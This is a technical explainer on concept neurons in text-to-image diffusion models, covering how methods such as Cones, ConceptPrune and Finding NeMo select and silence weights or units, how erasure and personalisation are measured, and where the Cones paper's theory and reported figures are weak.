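# Concept neurons in text-to-image diffusion models: finding them, switching them and judging what the edits show

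## What a neuron is in an image generator

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Concept neurons are small parts of such a network that researchers single out because changing them makes one particular thing appear in the pictures or disappear from them. That thing may be a subject, meaning one individual item known from a few photographs, such as a certain cat. It may also be a concept, meaning anything a prompt can name, such as an object class, a person, a style or an attribute. *Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced concept neurons in diffusion models.

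Interest in concept neurons is partly practical. A user may want a generator to draw their own cat, and a company may want one that cannot draw nudity or imitate a living painter. Both would rather change a few numbers than retrain the model. Researchers also want to localise concepts, that is, to identify which parts of a model control them. A successful edit looks like evidence of where a concept is located. The strength of that evidence depends on exactly what the researchers edited, and they use the word "neuron" for quite different things.

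The name "concept neuron" comes from neuroscience. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) uses it for brain cells that fire for a picture of one thing and also for its name, and reports 61 of them among 2,512 recorded neurons. *Cones* uses a different test because its concept neurons are weights, which are fixed numbers and can't fire when a concept comes up as brain cells do. A weight qualifies if shrinking it brings the model closer to drawing the subject.

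### From prompt to picture

Much of this research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 or the closely related version 1.5. Version 1.4 consists of a text encoder, a network called the U-Net that removes noise, and a decoder.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), pads the list to 77 tokens and outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each. It comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the description of versions 1-1 to 1-4 by their developer, CompVis, the encoder stayed fixed while the image generator was trained. In the paper behind the model, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues instead trained their text encoder and U-Net together.

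The U-Net works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, rather than on pixels. For a 512 by 512 pixel picture, the latent is a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, which makes 16,384 numbers instead of the 786,432 in the pixel version. These numbers start as pure Gaussian noise. The random seed determines the noise, so a different seed normally gives a different picture for the same prompt.

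Given the noisy latent, the text vectors and the current time step, the U-Net outputs an estimate of the noise. A sampling rule subtracts part of that estimate, and the U-Net runs again on the result. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, put the usual number of rounds for this generation of models in the tens, for example 50. Most users also apply guidance. In each round the U-Net makes one estimate with the prompt, $\epsilon_y$, and one with empty text, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

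$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_y-\epsilon_\varnothing),$$

with $s=7.5$ in the *Cones* experiments. After the last round the decoder expands the latent into pixels in a single pass. The same U-Net weights serve in every round, so setting one of them to zero alters all 50.

Training teaches the U-Net to estimate noise. It takes the latent $z_0$ of a training picture with caption $y$, mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to a degree that depends on a randomly drawn time step $t$, and penalises the squared error of the estimate:

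$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z_0,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert_2^2\right],\qquad z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net with weights $\theta$, $\tau(y)$ stands for the text vectors, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as $t$ grows, so late time steps are nearly all noise. The loss does not specify where in the U-Net the ability to draw a cat should be stored. If a small set of weights does control how the model draws cats, no one designed it that way, and researchers can find those weights only by experiment.

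### Keys, values and feed-forward weights

The time step enters the U-Net as an added vector inside its residual blocks, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains. The text takes a different route, through the cross-attention layers. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, point out that in most text-to-image models this is the prompt's only way in, which is why so many searches begin there. The formula is

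$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y).$$

$\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's intermediate image features, with one vector per image position, and $d$ is a scaling factor. Each position produces a query, and each token produces a key and a value. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every position against every token. Softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the sum of the tokens' values multiplied by those weights. These weights form the attention map, which *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes as aligning the relevant text with regions of the image. At positions where the cat is taking shape, the token "cat" should receive most of the weight.

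The key weights $W_K$ therefore determine where in the picture a word takes effect, and the value weights $W_V$ determine what it contributes there. If all keys are set to zero, every score is equal and every position receives the same even blend of the prompt's values, so the content still arrives but in no particular place. If all values are set to zero, no content arrives. This fits the observations of Hintersdorf and colleagues that blocking the value layers cuts off the text signal, while blocking the key layers often spoils the match between picture and prompt. Each layer runs the calculation several times in parallel, in separate attention heads. Value output number $j$ belongs to head $\lfloor j/d_h\rfloor$, where $d_h$ is the number of outputs per head (*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, 2026).

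After cross-attention comes a feed-forward layer, which transforms each image position separately, without consulting its neighbours or the prompt. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, write its two steps, leaving out constant terms, as

$$h=\sigma(W_1 z),\qquad z'=W_2 h.$$

The first matrix and the activation function $\sigma$ produce a list of activations $h$, which the second matrix, $W_2$, converts into the layer's output. The function is GEGLU, in which half of the first matrix's outputs gate the other half. A common interpretation is that each entry of $h$ detects some pattern at that position, and the matching column of $W_2$ is what the layer adds when the pattern is present. The word "cat" can influence this calculation only through what attention has already mixed into $z$. Chavhan and colleagues look for concept neurons in $W_2$, across the 16 feed-forward layers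 of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Four meanings of "neuron"

Liu and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single weight, one learned number in a key or value matrix of an attention layer. Chavhan and colleagues also work with single weights but warn that these "weight neurons" differ from the neurons that make up a layer's output. Setting one weight to zero removes one input's contribution to one output and changes nothing else in the layer.

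Hintersdorf and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a unit, which is one output value of a layer, here a value layer in cross-attention. Each unit combines 768 weights, one for every number in a text vector, so silencing it has the same effect as setting all 768 to zero. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) also uses the unit sense, but its "concept neurons" are outputs of an activation function in the U-Net's residual blocks, which are separate from cross-attention. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a closely related sense, in which a neuron is a whole vector of weights inside a key or value matrix, with a direction and a length.

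A third group of researchers doubts that individual weights or units are the right things to look for, because a single one may take part in several concepts. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) instead train a sparse autoencoder, an added network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature is a direction in that activity. Features belong to the added network, and checking the generator's own weights one by one won't reveal them.

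The largest "neuron" is an entire linear module, a full weight matrix with its constant terms. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this definition for their method CeFlune in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. They compare a module to a voxel in a brain scan, a small volume of tissue containing many nerve cells. They call the module a "Unit Neuron", an unfortunate term because "unit" ordinarily means only one of a module's many outputs.

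| "Neuron" means | Example study | What one neuron comprises | What the researchers do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single weight | Liu and colleagues | One number in a key or value matrix | Set it to zero |
| A layer's output unit | Hintersdorf and colleagues | One output of a value layer, fed by 768 weights | Set the output to zero |
| A sparse autoencoder feature | Cywiński and Deja | A direction across 1,280 activations | Multiply its activation by a negative number |
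| A whole linear module | Li and colleagues | A full weight matrix and its constant terms | Retrain it |

Neuron counts from different studies are not comparable because the studies define a neuron differently. CeFlune counts each of the 264 linear modules in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as one neuron. To erase the concept "parachute", it changes six of them, which together contain 11.17 million weights. ConceptPrune changes fewer than a million weights, spread across 16 modules. CeFlune's edit is therefore more than ten times the size of ConceptPrune's, although it involves fewer modules.

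### Silencing that adds and silencing that removes

Silencing means setting a weight or a unit's output to zero. Researchers record which candidates to silence in a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per candidate. To silence weights, they multiply each weight by its mask entry. *Cones* marks concept neurons with 0, so the mask can be applied directly, whereas *ConceptPrune* marks them with 1, so the mask must be inverted first.

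The effects differ far more than the notation. In *Cones*, silencing makes the subject appear. The user supplies three to five photographs of, say, a particular cat and ties them to a made-up word, V*. Before the edit, a prompt for "a V* cat" gives an arbitrary cat. Liu and colleagues then zero the weights that their method selects, and the same prompt gives a likeness of the cat in the photographs, in whatever setting the rest of the prompt describes. The edit only removes weights, so these are "the cat's neurons" in the odd sense that they were keeping the output from matching the photographs.

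In most later work, by contrast, silencing part of the model removes something from its output. Chavhan and colleagues silence weights so that Van Gogh's style disappears. Hintersdorf and colleagues silence units so that the model stops reproducing a memorised image, a training picture that it otherwise returns almost exactly, whatever the random seed. This use of "neuron" is closer to the everyday sense, since the part is active in producing something that goes missing without it. An argument about where concepts are stored that fits one kind of result does not necessarily fit the other.

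Two of the four example studies in the table do not strictly silence anything. Cywiński and Deja push a feature's activation below zero, which subtracts the concept's direction from the layer's activity rather than just leaving it out. Li and colleagues retrain their modules for 600 updates, which, unlike zeroing a weight, can add new behaviour.

### The shared procedure

For all these differences, the methods go through much the same sequence.

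1. Choose the kind of neuron and the region to search. Liu and colleagues search key and value weights only, Chavhan and colleagues only the second feed-forward matrix. Anything outside the region stays invisible, however much it matters.
2. Gather examples. These may be photographs of a subject, or paired prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat". Li and colleagues contrast a prompt naming the concept with empty text.
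3. Score every candidate. *Cones* uses gradients, which estimate how the loss would change if a weight shrank a little. The other example studies compare activity with and without the concept.
4. Set a threshold, and call whatever lies beyond it a concept neuron.
5. Intervene, by silencing, rescaling or retraining.
6. Generate pictures and check them, both for the target and for everything that ought to have stayed the same.

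Scores based on activity show where a signal is present when the concept is in the prompt, but an intervention is needed to show that the concept depends on that signal. Gradient scores estimate the effect of a small change to a weight, whereas silencing sets the weight to zero.

The threshold also deserves some suspicion. Chavhan and colleagues consider only the top $k$ per cent of weights in each row of the matrix and pick $k$ separately for each concept, so their finding that a tiny fraction of weights suffices partly reflects their choice of $k$. Hintersdorf and colleagues can better claim to have discovered their number, because they switch candidates back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and drop those that make no difference.

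### Measuring whether an edit worked

The most common measure is the CLIP score. CLIP maps texts and pictures to vectors in the same space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two of these vectors. Liu and colleagues use it to measure text alignment, which compares the generated picture with the prompt (minus the made-up word), and image alignment, which compares the generated picture with the photographs of the subject. Some studies multiply the cosine by 100, so 0.26 in one paper is 26 in another. In practice, scores fall in a narrow range. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 25.75 on everyday captions in the tests by Li and colleagues, and a model that has almost stopped following prompts still scores about 14.

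Image alignment is easy to overfit, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that merely copies the photographs will score well. In their single-subject comparison, Textual Inversion, which learns only a new word vector, has the highest image alignment (0.744) and the lowest text alignment (0.312). Text alignment is measured with the same CLIP version whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses, so the metric and the generator may share weaknesses.

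The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures general picture quality. An image classifier called Inception converts a large set of generated pictures and a large set of real ones into feature vectors, and the FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

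A lower FID is better. Chavhan and colleagues compute it using captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, to check that erasing a style has left other content intact. But the FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts, so it would barely change if a model lost one uncommon object completely or drew good pictures of the wrong things.

For removal, the central measure is the erasure rate, the share of generated images in which a detector does not find the concept. Li and colleagues define it as

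$$\mathrm{ER}=1-\mathbb{E}\left[s_c(x)\right],$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 if the detector finds concept $c$ in image $x$ and 0 if it does not. The detector's errors go straight into the result. Li and colleagues kept only prompts for which the unedited model had produced the concept in five test images out of five, and that unedited model still had a mean erasure rate of 14.17% over six concepts, from 0% for Van Gogh's style to 32% for the tench, a fish. Their criterion for nudity also counts exposed feet, bellies and armpits.

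A badly damaged model can also get a perfect erasure rate. In the same tests, SAeUron reached 100% on all six concepts, while its mean CLIP score fell to 14.07. Cywiński and Deja had reported good preservation of other content on a different benchmark. But tests can miss incomplete erasure if their prompts only name the concept outright. According to *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), narrower kinds of an erased concept, and combinations that include it, can easily get past the erasure.

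Damage to other concepts needs a separate test. Li and colleagues erase Van Gogh's style and then measure the erasure rate of concepts that should have survived, so a lower rate is better. They use five other painters as related concepts and five objects, such as a cup and a bicycle, as unrelated ones. The result depends heavily on which concepts are tested. ESD, an erasure method that retrains much of the U-Net, left the objects' rate unchanged at 0.7% but raised the painters' rate from 6.2% to 37.0%.

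## Finding the neurons for a photographed subject

In Cones, Liu and colleagues use a few photographs of a subject, such as a particular cat, to choose which weights to silence. They score the weights with the gradients of a loss that measures how badly the model reproduces the photographs.

### The loss from DreamBooth

The loss comes from DreamBooth, an earlier method that teaches a generator a new subject by retraining it. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) pair every photograph with the same short prompt, such as "a V* cat". V* stands for a rare token from the text encoder's vocabulary. An ordinary word like "special" already has a meaning that the model would have to unlearn, and the tokenizer may split a random string like "xxy5syt00" into single letters, which have strong associations of their own. The prompt includes "cat" so that the model can use what it has already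 learned about cats, including poses and angles that the photographs don't show. With a wrong category word, or none, training took longer and the results were worse.

The part of the loss that concerns the subject is

$$L_{\text{sub}}=\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert \hat x_\theta(x_t,t,c)-x\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $x$ is a photograph, $x_t$ the same photograph with noise mixed in, $c$ the text vectors of the prompt, $\hat x_\theta$ the model's reconstruction of the clean picture and $w_t$ a factor that depends on the time step. This is the ordinary training loss in different notation. Since $x_t$ is a known mixture of picture and noise, an estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture, and the two squared errors differ only by a factor that $w_t$ can absorb.

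Training on this part alone damages the model. It may gradually lose its knowledge of other cats and draw this one for every prompt with "cat" in it, a problem that Ruiz and colleagues call language drift. In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, for example, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a model on pictures of a moongate, a circular gate, and it then produced something like a moongate when prompted for a photo of a moon. The model may also lose variety and repeat the poses in the photographs.

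DreamBooth therefore adds a loss $L_{\text{pr}}$ of the same form, computed on other members of the category. Ruiz and colleagues have the original model generate about 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a cat", and the model in training must go on reconstructing these. Kumari and colleagues use 200 real pictures with similar captions instead. Liu and colleagues specify only that the pictures show different subjects from the same category. The full loss is

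$$L_{\text{con}}=L_{\text{sub}}+\lambda L_{\text{pr}}.$$

Ruiz and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ and train all layers of the image generator for about 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues instead use the same loss to decide which weights to silence. They do not report their value of $\lambda$.

### Where to search

Liu and colleagues take their search region from Custom Diffusion, a method by Kumari and colleagues. To see which layers matter when a model learns a subject, Kumari and colleagues retrained the whole U-Net and measured how much each layer's weights changed relative to their original size, $\lVert\theta'_l-\theta_l\rVert/\lVert\theta_l\rVert$. The cross-attention layers changed most on average, although they contain only 5% of the weights. Text enters these layers only through the key and value matrices, so Custom Diffusion trains just those matrices and the vector for V*. In Kumari and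 colleagues' tests, this worked about as well as training everything.

This is good evidence about where a model is easy to change, but weaker evidence about where it stored information about cats beforehand, since training may alter one layer to compensate for what another contains.

Custom Diffusion stores about 75 megabytes per subject, or roughly 19 million weights at four bytes each. Cones has about as many candidates if it searches the same matrices.

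### Which weights to shrink

Take a single weight $\theta$ and hold all the others fixed. Its gradient $g=\partial L_{\text{con}}/\partial\theta$ is the rate at which the loss rises as $\theta$ rises. Multiplying the weight by a factor $\alpha$ slightly below 1 changes it by $-(1-\alpha)\theta$, so the loss changes by approximately

$$L_{\text{con}}(\alpha\theta)-L_{\text{con}}(\theta)\approx-(1-\alpha)\,\theta g.$$

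Moving a weight $\theta$ slightly towards zero lowers the loss if $\theta g>0$, that is, if the weight and its gradient $g$ are both positive or both negative. Liu and colleagues use this test in their Theorem 3.1, defining a concept neuron as a weight for which $\theta g$ is positive. They leave out weights that would have to grow in magnitude to lower the loss, on the grounds that a weight can grow without limit but can shrink only to zero.

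How much a weight shrinks depends on its score $\theta g$ and a small step size $\rho$:

$$\alpha=1-\rho\,\theta g,\qquad\text{so the loss changes by about }-\rho\,(\theta g)^2.$$

Suppose a weight is 0.5, its gradient is 0.4 and the step size is 0.1. The score is 0.2 and the scaling factor is $1-0.1\times0.2=0.98$. The weight drops from 0.5 to 0.49, which changes the loss by about $0.4\times(-0.01)=-0.004$, so the weight passes the test. A weight of −0.3 with a gradient of 0.2 has a score of −0.06 and a scaling factor of 1.006. It fails because the loss would fall only if the weight moved further from zero.

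The result also depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the gradient of 0.4 is the sum of 0.6 from the photographs and −0.2 from the category pictures, with $\lambda=1$. Shrinking the weight then makes the model better at this cat and slightly worse at cats in general. With $\lambda=4$ the gradient would be $0.6-0.8=-0.2$, and the same weight would fail.

The test is weak on its own, because about half of all weights would pass if the signs of weights and gradients were unrelated. Liu and colleagues keep an average of only 1.32% of the attention layers' weights for one subject. So although the theorem states its condition as "if and only if", the algorithm rejects nearly all the weights that satisfy it.

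### Repeating the test

A single gradient is a noisy measurement, because each one comes from a couple of pictures, one random draw of noise and one time step per picture. It also describes the loss only at the weight's present value. Algorithm 1 in the paper therefore repeats the test many times:

1. Start with all candidate weights at their original values.
2. Compute the gradients of all candidates together and multiply each weight by its gradient.
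3. Add this score to the weight's running total.
4. Multiply each weight by $1-\rho\,\theta g$.
5. Go back to step 2 until there are $K$ scores for every weight.
6. Silence the weights whose total exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and leave the rest at their original values.

In symbols, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry,

$$M_p=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta^k\odot\nabla L_{\text{con}}(\theta^k),\qquad M=1-(M_p>\tau).$$

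Here $M$ is the mask, with a 0 for each concept neuron. If the gradient in the example stays at 0.4, the weight takes the values 0.5, 0.49 and 0.480 over three rounds. Its scores are 0.2, 0.196 and 0.192, which add up to 0.588. With a threshold of 0.5, this total is high enough for the weight to become a concept neuron.

Liu and colleagues first describe a simpler version, which would take the gradient at several values between the original weight and zero. That would have suited the purpose well, because the exact effect of silencing one weight is an average over the whole of that path:

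$$L_{\text{con}}(\theta)-L_{\text{con}}(0)=\int_0^1\theta\,g(\xi\theta)\,d\xi.$$

In Algorithm 1, each new value comes from the previous shrinking step instead. The values lie close together where the score is small and its sign is uncertain, and Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the selection more cautious. But the values need not come near zero. In the example, the weight has shrunk by less than 6% when the algorithm selects it for silencing.

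### The faster version trains a mask

In practice Liu and colleagues run a quicker procedure, which they derive in the appendix. They leave the weights alone and give each one a scaling factor $\xi$ that starts at 1, so that the network computes with $\xi\theta$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{con}}}{\partial\xi}=\theta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{con}}}{\partial(\xi\theta)}.$$

The slope with respect to the scaling factor is thus the original weight times the gradient, which is almost the same score as before while $\xi$ is close to 1. Ordinary gradient descent on the scaling factors, with learning rate $\beta$, subtracts $\beta$ times this score at each step. The amount by which a factor has fallen after $K$ steps is therefore $\beta$ times the total score, and the threshold on the total becomes a threshold on the factor:

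$$\text{silence the weight if}\quad \xi^K<1-\beta\tau.$$

In the example the factor falls from 1 to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94. This implies a total score of $(1-0.94)/0.1=0.6$, close to the 0.588 from Algorithm 1. The threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of 0.95, so both versions select the weight.

The procedure can be seen as mask training. It adjusts millions of numbers by gradient descent to reduce the DreamBooth loss on the user's photographs, then rounds each one to 0 or 1. The photographs shape the list of neurons just as they shape the weights in DreamBooth, although the phrase "finding neurons" can suggest inspecting a finished network. A trained mask can therefore produce a likeness that no part of the original network contained.

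The resemblance to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) goes further. Liu and colleagues' own derivation includes the update for the effective weight $\gamma=\xi\theta$:

$$\gamma^{k+1}=\gamma^k-\beta\,\theta^2\odot\nabla L_{\text{con}}(\gamma^k).$$

This is fine-tuning with a separate learning rate for each weight, proportional to the square of its original value. Given equal gradients, a weight of 0.5 moves a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.05. Large weights are also more likely to be selected, because the score is the weight times the gradient. Cones differs from Custom Diffusion in its last step. It discards the new weight values, which Custom Diffusion keeps, and records only which weights shrank past the threshold.

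Cones also needs a similar amount of training to DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion. Liu and colleagues write of "a few gradient computations" in their introduction, but in their experiments they train Cones for 1,000 steps with two pictures per step. They train DreamBooth for 800 steps with one picture per step and Custom Diffusion for 600 steps with four. Cones does save storage, because a list of positions takes up less space than a set of new weights.

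### From a slight shrinkage to zero

Theorem 3.1 concerns a slight change to one weight. Cones sets a few hundred thousand weights to zero together. A more complete estimate of the effect, for a set $S$ of silenced weights, is

$$\Delta L\approx-\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i g_i+\frac12\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}\theta_i\theta_j H_{ij},$$

where $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the gradient of weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. The theorem covers one term of the first sum. The double sum runs over tens of billions of pairs, and nothing in the theorem limits its size.

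An example with two weights shows what can go wrong. Suppose the loss is $(a+b-0.6)^2$, with $a$ and $b$ both at 0.5. The loss is then 0.16, each gradient is 0.8 and each score is 0.4, so both weights pass. Silencing either one lowers the loss to 0.01, but silencing both raises it to 0.36, more than twice the starting value.

Liu and colleagues do not rely on the theorem alone. Their algorithm moves all the weights at once and recomputes the gradients after every step, so later scores take earlier changes into account. This helps, but it doesn't solve the problem of rounding. In the example with $a$ and $b$, gradient descent would shrink both weights to 0.3, where the loss is zero. Both scaling factors would be 0.6, so any threshold would silence both weights or neither, whereas the best mask silences just one.

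Judging by the published settings, rounding seems to change the selected weights far more than training does. For a single subject, the base learning rate is 0.00002, which Liu and colleagues multiply by the number of graphics processors and the batch size. With one processor and batches of two, the rate is 0.00004. If a weight kept a score of 0.2 through all 1,000 steps, plain gradient descent would lower its scaling factor by only 0.008, to 0.992. The paper does not name the optimiser. Adam, a common choice, takes steps of roughly the size of the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient, so it could lower a factor by about 0.04. The relation between the scaling factor and the summed scores would then no longer hold. Unless the scores were far larger than in this example, training shrinks the selected weights by a few per cent at most, and Cones then removes them completely.

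Experiments show that such a large jump produces the right cat, but this does not follow from the theorem. In support of the finding, Liu and colleagues trained the selected weights at lower and lower numerical precision, until each could only be on or off, and saw little visible difference in the pictures.

Another claim in the theorem is that the loss falls in proportion to $(\theta g)^2$. The score $\theta g$ is squared only because the step rule shrinks higher-scoring weights by a larger percentage. Take two weights with scores of 0.2 and 0.1 and a step size of 0.1. The rule shrinks them by 2% and 1%, and the loss falls by 0.004 and 0.001, a ratio of four to one. If both shrink by 2%, the loss falls by 0.004 and 0.002, a ratio of two to one. Silencing shrinks every selected weight by 100%, so the unsquared score is the better first estimate of what each contributes. The algorithm adds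 up unsquared scores, so the list of neurons doesn't change, but using the squares to rank neurons by importance would exaggerate the differences between them.

### Settings that the paper leaves open

Liu and colleagues do not report the value of the threshold $\tau$. It would mean little without the number of training steps, because the total scores grow during training. A weight with a steady score of 0.2 passes a threshold of 0.5 in the third round, and a weight with a steady score of 0.001 also passes it if training lasts long enough. The share of weights selected varies between subjects (1.32% ± 0.29 percentage points), which would fit a fixed threshold better than a fixed quota. As in ConceptPrune, the small number of neurons therefore partly reflects the choice of threshold.

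It is also unclear whether Cones trains the vector for V*. Liu and colleagues write that Cones only deactivates a few parameters, and neither version of the algorithm has a step that trains the vector. But their appendix says they initialise V* with the same rare token as Custom Diffusion, which then trains the vector. If Cones also trained it, the likeness would not come from the mask alone.

A bigger uncertainty is which layers Liu and colleagues searched. They write that they follow Custom Diffusion and search the "K-V attention layers", which suggests cross-attention. But when they show how little the neurons for a cat and a wooden pot overlap, they name a value matrix in "attn1". In Diffusers, the software library that uses such names, "attn1" usually means self-attention, in which positions in the image exchange information with one another, and "attn2" means cross-attention.

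The difference affects what the neurons do, because in self-attention the keys and values come from the image features. The word V* could affect the silenced weights only through what cross-attention had already mixed into the image. Custom Diffusion's reason for choosing its matrices, that text enters only there, would not apply. The search may have covered both kinds of attention, or the label may be a mistake.

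The storage figures are weak evidence that the search covered more than Custom Diffusion's matrices. Liu and colleagues report 1.43 megabytes for one subject, which is about 360,000 weights at four bytes per position. If these are 1.32% of the candidates, there were about 27 million candidates, compared with Custom Diffusion's 19 million. But a file format that needs more than four bytes per position would explain the difference equally well.

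The later code for *Cones 2*, a successor method by many of the same researchers, does not settle the matter because it contains no weight mask. The software, released by damo-vilab, fine-tunes the text encoder and saves only the resulting shift in the vector for a word such as "dog", which takes up 5 kilobytes per subject. The user then supplies a layout showing where each subject should go. This small file can hold a subject's likeness, so drawing a particular dog doesn't require a search for neurons in the U-Net.

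### Later ways of choosing the weights

Later methods for photographed subjects also use a small set of weights, but choose and use it differently. In *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) want one model to learn a series of subjects without forgetting the earlier ones. They criticise Cones for resource-intensive training and for success rates that drop as the number of subjects grows. Their method, Concept Neuron Selection, also looks for single weights in the key and value matrices of cross-attention, here in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but finds them without gradients.

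An automatic captioning program first describes each photograph. The score of a weight is its absolute size times the strength of the text signal that it multiplies:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert c_j\rVert_2,$$

where $c_j$ collects the $j$th number of the text vectors across all tokens of the caption. Weights above a threshold for every photograph of the subject form the "base neurons". When Liao and colleagues compared the selections for more and more prompts, about 53% of the selected weights came up every time, whatever the prompt was about. They concluded that these weights serve image generation in general. To remove them from the list, they run 20 varied prompts, mark the weights that all 20 select, and subtract those from the base neurons. What remains are the concept neurons, which they train for 500 steps together with the vector for the subject's token. The general weights stay in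 the model unchanged.

The photographs affect this selection only through their captions. If photographs of two tabby cats had identical captions, the method would select the same concept neurons for both, so the likeness to a particular cat must come from the training that follows. In Cones, which keeps no newly trained values (unless V* has a trained vector), the likeness has to come from the choice of weights.

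The 53% overlap comes from a different score, so the figure doesn't apply to Cones. It does show why a selection needs a comparison with unrelated prompts, which Cones doesn't make. Its only safeguard is the category part of the loss, which for a cat involves other cats but no bicycles or landscapes. Cones could therefore select a weight whose removal changes every picture the model makes, as long as the loss on the cat pictures falls.

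*SCNS* (2026) searches for the smallest set of concept neurons that is sufficient for a subject, rather than scoring weights one at a time. It assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a neuron adds less when the set already contains others that do similar work. In the two-weight example, a joint rule of this kind can separate $a$ from $b$, which individual scores cannot do, because adding $b$ gains nothing once $a$ is in the set.

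## Making one or several subjects appear

Liu and colleagues apply a mask from Cones by multiplying the attention weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by it once, then generating pictures as usual. After this edit, the outline of the subject appears in the attention map for V*, and the subject itself appears in the finished picture. This connects the silenced weights with the word V*, but less firmly than it may seem, because an attention map depends on the image features as well as on the word. Once a particular cat takes shape in the picture, the map for V* will tend to have a cat-shaped region, whatever kind of edit produced the cat. A map from the same model after DreamBooth training would be a useful comparison, but the paper doesn't include one.

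Liu and colleagues trained the selected weights at four decreasing levels of numerical precision: 32-bit numbers, 16-bit numbers, four possible values per weight, and on/off. All four versions produced pictures that looked similar by eye, but the paper gives no scores for them.

So zero seems to be about as good as any value that training would find for these weights. However, the 32-bit version is weak evidence that the search picked the right weights, because a few hundred thousand freely trained weights might learn to produce a cat wherever they are. The on/off version is a stronger test because it only selects which weights to set to zero (unless Cones also trains the vector for V*). Silencing the same number of randomly chosen weights would test that selection directly, but Liu and colleagues do not report such a control.

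Cones offers some evidence that the mask leaves the rest of the category unchanged. Given the prompt "photo of a teddybear", without V*, a model customised with Custom Diffusion still draws bears with features of the photographed one. After the Cones edit, the bears vary much as they do in the original model. This is a single example, but it is relevant to the worry that Cones might switch off weights needed for every picture.

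### Joining the masks of several subjects

For several subjects, each has its own made-up word and its own mask. Since 0 marks a concept neuron, multiplying two masks entry by entry silences every weight that is on either list:

$$M_{\text{joint}}=M_{\text{cat}}\odot M_{\text{pot}}.$$

With the joint mask for a cat and a wooden pot, the model generates both subjects from a prompt containing both made-up words, without further training. Liu and colleagues call this additivity.

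It is a surprising result, because the search for the cat's neurons took place with the pot's neurons still active. If $S$ is the set of weights silenced for the cat and $T$ the set for the pot, the cat's loss after the joint edit is

$$L_{\text{cat}}(S\cup T)=L_{\text{cat}}(S)+\big[L_{\text{cat}}(S\cup T)-L_{\text{cat}}(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the damage the pot's mask does to the cat. Joining the masks works if this damage is small and the cat's mask does equally little damage to the pot. The evidence that it is small is a set of example pictures with two or three subjects, as the paper gives no separate scores for masks joined this way. In a side-by-side comparison, the joint masks also gave better pictures than Custom Diffusion's method for merging separately trained subjects without retraining.

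Liu and colleagues refine the joint mask to improve results by removing small conflicts between the individual masks. They add up the DreamBooth losses of all the subjects and run the search again, considering only weights already in the joint set. Weights that no longer pass the threshold return to their original values. For two subjects, a fresh search through all the attention weights works about as well, but with more subjects the combined loss becomes complicated and the fresh search often fails.

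Refinement can only remove weights from the joint set, but the published sizes are hard to reconcile with that. The average mask for one subject covers 1.32% of the weights, so four masks of that size cover at most 5.28%, yet the average mask for four subjects covers 7.01%. Either the individual masks behind the four-subject results were larger than the single-subject average, or the final search was not confined to the joint set. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The figures for two subjects also look odd. The list takes up 3.41 megabytes, which at the usual ratio of storage to mask size would mean about 3.1% of the weights, but the reported figure is 2.43%.

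### Scores in the original experiments

Liu and colleagues wrote 20 prompts for each group of subjects, varying the background, style and attributes, and generated 50 pictures per prompt. Each pair of scores below gives text alignment first and image alignment second.

| Subjects | Weights silenced | Storage for Cones | Cones | Custom Diffusion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32% | 1.43 MB | 0.361 / 0.725 | 0.352 / 0.722 | 0.344 / 0.731 |
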